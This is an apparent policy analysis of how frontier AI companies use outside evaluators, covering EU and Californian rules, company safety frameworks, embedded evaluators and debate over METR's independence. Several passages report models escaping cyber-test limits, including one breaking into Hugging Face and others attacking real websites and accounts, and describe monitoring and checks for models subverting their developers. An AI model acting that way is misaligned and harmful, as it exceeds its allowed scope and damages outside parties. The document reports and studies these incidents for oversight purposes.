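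Anthropic told METR that the cuts were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, publicly made the same argument and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If the assessment is right that AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing the methods responsible could make the problem worse.

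But it is only a reason to keep the details from competitors. The Commons committee had asked about the redactions on 27 November. White replied that Anthropic could not give it the unredacted report or the omitted information, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. A parliamentary committee is not a competitor, though it might leak the details. Mowshowitz thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, but wanted the US Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

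Some weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra thought it was premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" AI companies, because there were no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies did not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. METR's assessment faces the same difficulty. A second team with access to the redacted evidence could test how much the conclusion depends on METR's judgment, without Anthropic having to publish anything its competitors could use.

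## Framework documents written for European and Californian law, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them when they like. Since 2025, European and Californian rules have also called for developers of the most powerful models to keep a written framework on catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second document to meet these rules.

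The legal framework has to cover subjects that the company did not choose, and in California the company can face a civil penalty for breaking it. The voluntary framework can cover fewer dangers or go further. When Anthropic announced its compliance document in December 2025, it said its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to set out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Anthropic writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but is not meant to be comprehensive. Definitions can also differ. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower threshold for severe harm than in its voluntary one.

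The European rules require companies to use outside evaluators and to disclose whether they did, while California requires only the disclosure.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as models with systemic risk. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, sets out the details. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls the Code voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it another way. The Code's provisions on outside evaluation are therefore not law in themselves, but a signatory that ignores them loses its easiest way of proving compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's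 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could demand information, access to a model or a recall from 2 August 2026.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the central clause, under which signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to their own testing. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, and every signatory must consider at least four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

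The duty to use outside evaluators applies whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. Outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that a company must finish before it puts a model on the European market and must use to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators therefore start work before the company reaches its conclusion, which none of the three current voluntary frameworks requires.

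The company still makes the decision, and evaluators cannot veto it. The deadline is also tied to when the model goes on the market. The Code asks for lighter tests throughout development, but the company can run these with its own staff, so employees could be using a model for months before any outsider sees it.

### The two exceptions

A company can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify as a reference, a model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or must have gone through the full assessment and had its report sent to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then has to establish three things about the new model:

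- It creates no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It has no known differences, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes this exception as broad. The speaker's example is a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can rely on that work for the smaller models, provided they have similar protections.

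That is a sensible way to save scarce evaluators' time, but it has two weaknesses. A model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. Small gains could also add up, because a model only slightly better than the one before could qualify for the exception and then become the reference for the next. The Code asks companies to leave a wide margin for error in these comparisons, but the companies make the comparisons themselves.

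The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company can go ahead, but it must count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's voluntary framework also excuses the company when no evaluator is available, but does not require a search.

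### What evaluators and the public learn

An evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. It is unclear whether a fee for the evaluation counts as dependence. If it did, few evaluators could work for pay, so financial dependence presumably means being unable to operate without the company's money.

The company reports on the outside work to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it may redact only where national security law requires it. It must explain why it chose the evaluators, what access they had, and whether and how their findings affected the decision to go ahead, and it must include any reports they wrote, as far as confidentiality allows. A company that used no outside evaluators must justify the exception it relied on.

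The public may learn much less, because Samwald and colleagues require companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not mention outside evaluators.

Signatories must also let independent evaluators study a model free of charge after its release, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where available. The company cannot normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This is a stronger right to publish than OpenAI gives its assessors, but the 30-day limit appears only in the rules on evaluation after release. For evaluations before release, the Code preserves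 existing confidentiality obligations, so it may allow a contract that keeps findings about an unreleased model secret.

### What "appropriate" access could mean

The Code entitles evaluators to "adequate" access, which can include a model's internal workings and a version without safety training "as appropriate". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a level of access to match each of these three standards.

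| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
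| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

Black-box access is a poor way to find rare behaviour, though it is more useful than it sounds because evaluators may get a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities could see the risk after a single prompt. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, which ARC Evals could not do when it tested GPT-4.

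The lowest level would be hard to defend for most new frontier models. Signatories recognise in the Code's introductory recitals that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the levels correctly, AL2 would be the usual minimum. The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and gives fine-tuning as an example, which would point to AL3 in some cases. The AI Office could settle which level is required by issuing guidance.

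Companies have reasons to resist giving evaluators more access to their models. An evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities, and a malicious one could use an unrestricted version to help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents. They are less sure about newer tools for studying a model without exposing its secrets. These tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them widely.

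The time evaluators get with a model may be the easiest thing to check. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The 20 days include time for designing and debugging tests, so a team with its tests ready might need fewer, but less than a week is well short of the Code's figure.

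### California's disclosure law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations is not a "frontier model" under the law, regardless of its capabilities.

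A large developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It could probably satisfy this by writing that it uses outsiders when it sees fit. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it can comply by reporting that it involved none.

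The California legislature considered amendments that would have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers left this requirement for developers out of the final law.

Disclosure can still put pressure on a company. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and it must describe and justify its redactions as fully as the reasons for them allow. Californian reports may also help people check compliance with the European Code. If a company reports in California that no outsider tested a model it sells in Europe, readers can ask which of the Code's exceptions it used.

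The law also requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, so the state's attorney general can enforce any promise in it to use external evaluators. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to write that it "may" use evaluators instead of "will".

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that OpenAI keeps for the EU. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts most of these risks into three tiers. In biology, the second and third tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's voluntary framework.

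In its one-paragraph section on outside experts, OpenAI states that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" to help assess risks or decide whether safeguards are sufficient. The table compares this wording with that of the voluntary framework.

| Outside work | Voluntary framework, April 2025 | Legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of capabilities | "Will" arrange them if it judges deeper testing warranted and they are available and feasible | "May" include third-party evaluators |
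| Attacks on safeguards | Conditional on OpenAI's judgment, particularly for models over High | "May" include them for models "approaching or reaching a new risk tier" |
| Opinions for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Optional, but any opinion given must reach SAG | Optional, with no rule on what happens to them |
| Security checks | Third-party audits for models that reach High | External assessments, including SOC 2 audits, with no threshold stated |

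The document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties is therefore weaker on outside testing than the one it wrote by choice. Because the legal document uses the word "may", OpenAI could decide that deeper testing is warranted and still not look for an evaluator, without breaching the document. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that Californian law requires it to comply with the framework.

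Other passages give external evaluators a slightly larger role. OpenAI says it considers "resource-intensive third party evaluations", along with expert red-teaming and consultations, when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. This describes a practice but doesn't promise an evaluation of any particular model. It may still have some legal force, because the statement could be misleading if OpenAI never used such evaluations.

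Despite the optional wording, OpenAI has signed the European Code and so has agreed to outside evaluation unless an exception applies. The fuller framework it gives the AI Office may also contain a firmer commitment. But someone who read only the public document would not learn of this.

In the section on model reporting, OpenAI promises to document its risk assessments in a Model Report and publish details when a model launches. The section does not mention outside evaluators, although both the Code and the Californian law require reports to cover them. Every six months, OpenAI will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model is materially unchanged, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe under the Code. If a model has changed enough to need a new risk assessment, the Code's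 rule on outside evaluation applies again, though the company can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

At least every 12 months, OpenAI will assess whether the framework is adequate and, for the EU, write a plan to correct any failure to follow it. Neither the framework nor the Code requires an outsider to take part. Anthropic's voluntary policy does require a regular third-party compliance check.

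### Anthropic's and Google's documents

Anthropic says its compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. It also says the document explains how the company grades capabilities, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Anthropic's summary of the framework does not mention outside evaluators, though Californian law requires the framework to describe the company's approach to using them.

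Anthropic supported the law partly because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The law still allows a company to remove a promise about evaluators from its framework, but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic's proposals for legislation have since become stronger. The core elements it listed for a federal law in December 2025 included public frameworks, reports on new models and whistleblower protection, but not a duty to use evaluators. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not require outside testing of new models.

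It is unclear whether Google keeps a separate public document for these laws. Google signed the Code, so the word "required" in its voluntary promise to involve external parties could cover the Code's rule on evaluators. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has nearly the same title as the Code's "Safety and Security Model Report" and contains sections on independent testing for three of the Code's four main risks. This suggests Google had the Code in mind, but the company had arranged similar tests of earlier models.

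The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the fuller frameworks companies published as legal deadlines approached still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". OpenAI's document supports that criticism, although the Code calls for more than OpenAI's text suggests.

### A model well below every threshold

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in Europe and California, and the model is advanced enough for both sets of rules to apply. The company's previous model, which has been through the full European assessment, solved 30% of a set of simple hacking tasks and answered 60% of a set of biology questions. The new model scores 45% on the hacking tasks and 60% on the biology questions. It cannot carry out a complete cyberattack or guide a novice through making a weapon, so it is far below the company's voluntary thresholds.

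None of the three voluntary frameworks would require an outside evaluation. OpenAI could decide that the low scores did not warrant deeper testing. No alert would have prompted Google DeepMind to consult experts. Anthropic's rule on outside review would not apply, because it covers only "highly capable" models, a threshold that Williams and Freund call "a very high bar".

The European Code would probably require an outside evaluation, at least for cyberattacks. A rise from 30% to 45% is hard to call minor, so the company could not easily claim that the new model was similarly safe. It would have to find qualified evaluators and have them test the model's hacking ability before the European release. Charnock and colleagues' AL2 might be the right level of access for a jump of this size. The company could skip outside tests in biology if nothing else increased that risk. It would have to make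 the same comparison for manipulation and loss of control. If the new model were instead a smaller version that scored 25% and 50%, it might need no outside evaluation at all.

In California, the company would only have to report how far third parties were involved. If it released the model there but not in Europe, it could report that it had involved none. OpenAI's public legal framework would also allow this, because it makes outside input optional.

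The European rule could therefore catch an error that the voluntary frameworks rely on the company to notice. If staff had failed to draw out the model's full hacking ability, an outside team might find that the model could solve 80% of the tasks. But the company also runs the benchmarks that determine whether the exception applies. If the same failure had produced a score of 30% instead of 45%, the new model would have looked no more dangerous than the old one, and the company could have released it without an outside test.

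## Evaluators inside the companies and pending revisions, August to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company, with closer access than their safety frameworks had promised. An embedded evaluator has continuing access like an employee's, and can observe a model during development instead of testing it when it is nearly finished. The companies made these promises in essays, announcements and a White House accord, but have not yet added them to their frameworks. OpenAI was also working on a new framework after several security incidents that summer.

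### OpenAI's plan to rewrite its framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin attributes the decision to an unreleased OpenAI model having broken into Hugging Face during a test, and to the company's conclusion that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The framework's provisions on outsiders date from April 2025, when OpenAI replaced its original audit promise.

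OpenAI's immediate changes were to its own monitoring. It had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI stops the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared the next framework.

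An outsider could usefully check a system like this. Someone who had asked OpenAI in June which models it was monitoring might have noticed the gap, which a capability test of the model that escaped would not have revealed. But the 2025 clauses on outside testing apply to particular deployments, and that model was unreleased.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 provisions still apply. According to eWeek, the bigger test would be whether the next version made the emergency safeguards permanent. It is equally important whether OpenAI gives outsiders a role in checking unreleased models.

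### Outside tests that reached real systems

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two accidents from that summer in which its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cyber evaluations run by outside evaluators.

The UK AI Security Institute had asked AI agents to break into a simulated network. It switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities, and gave them live internet access so they could download tools as an attacker would. Some of the agents then used real accounts and services outside the simulation. The institute found 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the others another company's models. It had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and identified this as a possible cause.

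The security company Irregular had meant to keep its test offline and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The invented name of the target also happened to belong to a real website, and a model broke into it, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

The institute noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, which was a long delay given that the model had been misbehaving on the open internet. OpenAI said it would set up clearer ways to report incidents and review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees their scope, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a test must stop. It did not yet set any new rules for testers.

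The incidents complicate the case for giving evaluators more access. To find out what a model can do, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse requests, but a mistake with such a version can harm other people. That risk is a good reason for stricter containment, and companies could also use it as an excuse to turn evaluators away, because the 2025 framework does not guarantee them any minimum level of access. On this evidence, the companies' own tests are no safer. OpenAI was running the model that attacked Hugging Face, and eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

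### Anthropic's pledge and its terms for METR

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, a few days after a researcher resigned from the company and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading AI company would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards that limited the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

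Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever other companies did. Evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trained them.

An embedded evaluator's job is much broader than that of the outside reviewer in Anthropic's policy, who reads a Risk Report that the executives have usually already approved. An embedded evaluator could learn of a problem during training, while staff could still correct it. The job also overlaps with the yearly compliance check, but someone inside the company could notice a missed test in the week it was due.

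Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. These conversations could be more valuable than the tools, because METR had to arrange formal interviews for its first review of an Anthropic report and had completed only one by publication.

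Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, these include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of Anthropic's models. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. These are better terms than METR had in May, when Anthropic could have blocked its review altogether.

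The main weakness is that Anthropic decides which passages fall into the categories. For example, if METR found that a new design made a model harder to monitor, Anthropic might be able to remove the explanation and leave only the conclusion. Readers would at least learn that METR disagreed with the cut.

The heavily redacted assessment that METR published three weeks later is imperfect evidence of the new terms. METR states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from it, a broader power than the one described in October. But METR began the work in August, before the pledge, so it may have been working under an earlier agreement.

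### Accenture and SecureBio

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, before it named METR. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

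Accenture can supply more staff than any nonprofit, but it also has more reason to keep Anthropic happy. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that money from a common fund or governments would be better, but said neither source existed yet.

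In October Anthropic said that an evaluator should have expertise in testing advanced models and be independent, which means holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet the independence standard, because it is a very large firm with many other clients. But it might still not want to lose Anthropic as a client. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a report that made companies wary of Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

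Anthropic also named SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had helped it write tests for Claude Opus 4. SecureBio's expertise could fill a gap in Anthropic's policy, under which a model's abilities in biology never automatically trigger an outside review. METR's published reviews have covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so an evaluator with specialist knowledge of biological weapons would cover a different risk.

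Anthropic said in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The three organisations may therefore end up with quite different rights, and the publication terms for METR may not apply to Accenture.

### The White House accord

The US government then gave embedded evaluation some support. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

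Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. Anthropic summarised the part about outsiders as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could presumably meet that pledge by having an auditor check its paperwork once a year, or by giving evaluators a permanent office and access to unreleased models, though only the second would resemble what Amodei had proposed.

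The accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is harsh but largely fair, since each company can choose its own auditors. Still, a promise signed in front of the president may be more embarrassing to break than one published on a company's website. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine.

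### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Amodei. Ten days later, the company published what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin reports that OpenAI asks them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity well enough. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. They would also attack the safeguards with partial access to the systems' inner workings.

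Checking whether staff kept to the conditions would be new for OpenAI, whose 2025 framework has no provision for an outsider to check whether the company followed its own rules. The new document also covers training and internal use, while the framework's clauses on outside testing concern deployments.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training models and using them internally.

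Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

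OpenAI will give Apollo selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and the computing power to run its own tests. Apollo can use these to check a model's training as well as the finished model's behaviour. For instance, if training rewarded a model for hiding a mistake, Apollo might find the reward in the records even if the model behaved well in every test.

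METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again, after its three-week exercise in the autumn.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study the insides of models and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may make the models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but the main purpose is to help OpenAI rather than to judge it.

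The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Apollo at OpenAI, which are the clearest on each side.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Anthropic promised permanent access | Four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Free discussion only with employees OpenAI has approved |
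| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Commenting on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The arrangements differ most on conversations with staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She added that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all.

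Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but an employee who knew of a serious lapse would have to describe it in enough detail for Apollo to find other evidence, perhaps while the company was listening.

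OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, argued that the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were testing.

That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, because an assessor with a precise question and the right records may learn more than one who has broad access but doesn't know what to look for. But if OpenAI helps choose the questions and the records, an assessor is less likely to find a problem that nobody at the company had thought of. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and the work they would do, but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling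 the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman had offered, and Mowshowitz thought that claim plausible.

Companies have reason to be careful about security. In August METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models. Attackers who got into an evaluator's computers could do far more damage if those computers held unreleased models or training methods. OpenAI's requirement that assessors work in a secure environment on its premises and Anthropic's decision to supply METR's equipment both reduce that risk. A company can take either precaution without restricting which employees the evaluators may talk to.

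### The dispute over METR

METR is now an embedded evaluator at both companies, so its independence matters more than before. Four days after Amodei's September essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it lacks independence, staff and authority.

On independence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that accountants in similar circumstances would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost it a lot of money.

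Gyges then traced a less direct financial link. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspected that the money was always meant for METR but admitted being unable to prove it.

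METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work at the leading ones. The donation rule addresses a problem Karnofsky had raised, that Anthropic's staff might become major donors to the nonprofits that review the company. METR does acknowledge receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in the relevant report.

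As METR summarises it, the donation rule covers employees but not investors, so it would not exclude the indirect funding that worries Gyges. Excluding every such donor would be hard, because much of the money for AI safety research comes from a small number of people with ties to the industry. METR has a wide range of other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office, so losing the goodwill of one funder would probably not force it to close.

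Social ties are harder to deal with, and disclosure does not remove them. An evaluator may hesitate to accuse a friend of carelessness even if no money is involved, and Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports do not exclude friends. The best evidence of METR's independence is its published work, especially its May review, in which it found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. A reviewer anxious to please the company would be unlikely to publish that. But METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, so nobody yet knows how it would act if it thought a model too dangerous to release.

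The objection about staff is partly out of date. Gyges said METR had about 35 employees and doubted that more than a tiny fraction worked on evaluating models. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, and a month after the criticism it had six people inside Anthropic alone. Even so, six people cannot follow everything in a company of thousands. Two assessments are also planned at OpenAI, so METR may have to choose between studying one risk carefully and looking broadly for others.

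Evaluators need more than access and numbers. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, with which Anthropic is discussing evaluation work, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and methods that others can compare. She also said that repeating a test may require access to the model itself, EconoTimes reports. If only METR can see the evidence, a second team cannot easily find METR's mistakes.

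Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. METR can publish, but Anthropic can end its access, and a conflict-of-interest policy cannot change that. METR might still have considerable influence, because employees, customers and politicians would want to know why it had left, but it cannot require Anthropic to delay a model or correct a fault.

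### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR's findings in November raised the question of whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research. Crossing it is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. It is unclear whether Anthropic has reached a conclusion. Its letter to British MPs on 4 December did not resolve this, and its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed July's version 3.4 as the latest.

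Even a clear announcement would not immediately make a review compulsory, because the requirement in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework applies only to Risk Reports. The last one appeared on 14 August, so the next should appear by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic decided in December that a model had crossed the threshold, whether it had to get a review would depend on what the next report covered and what the public version left out.

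That report would probably be significantly redacted. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's November assessment on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The same reason would apply equally to Anthropic's own account of a model that was dramatically accelerating AI research.

The requirement is for a reviewer to assess the Risk Report, including its reasoning and redactions. METR's November study addressed a different question, so METR's presence inside the company would not by itself satisfy the requirement. Anthropic could ask METR to do the review as well, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) approved. A team that already knew the company could work faster than METR did when it took 39 days to draft its review of a single section. But that team might also have to judge measurements or safeguards on which it had already advised the staff, so adding a second organisation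 would be useful.

The LTBT can request a review without waiting for any of this.

### Promises outside the frameworks

Google DeepMind also ran a pilot in August of double-blind evaluation, in which the company and an outside evaluator each keep something hidden from the other. This could help when the evaluator fears that the company will train its model to pass the test, and the company fears exposing its secrets. Version 3.1 of the company's framework, dated four months before the pilot, does not mention the method.

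The table shows which of the recent promises appear in the companies' frameworks and how a company could withdraw them. The last row is for contrast.

| Promise | In the framework? | How the company could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | No | Let the pilot end, or end it early if its contracts allow |
| Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation | No | Not repeat the pilot |
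| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | End their access, subject to any contract |
| Outside audits or evaluation under the White House accord | No | Stop; the accord is voluntary |
| Outside review of an Anthropic Risk Report when the LTBT asks | Yes | Rewrite the policy |

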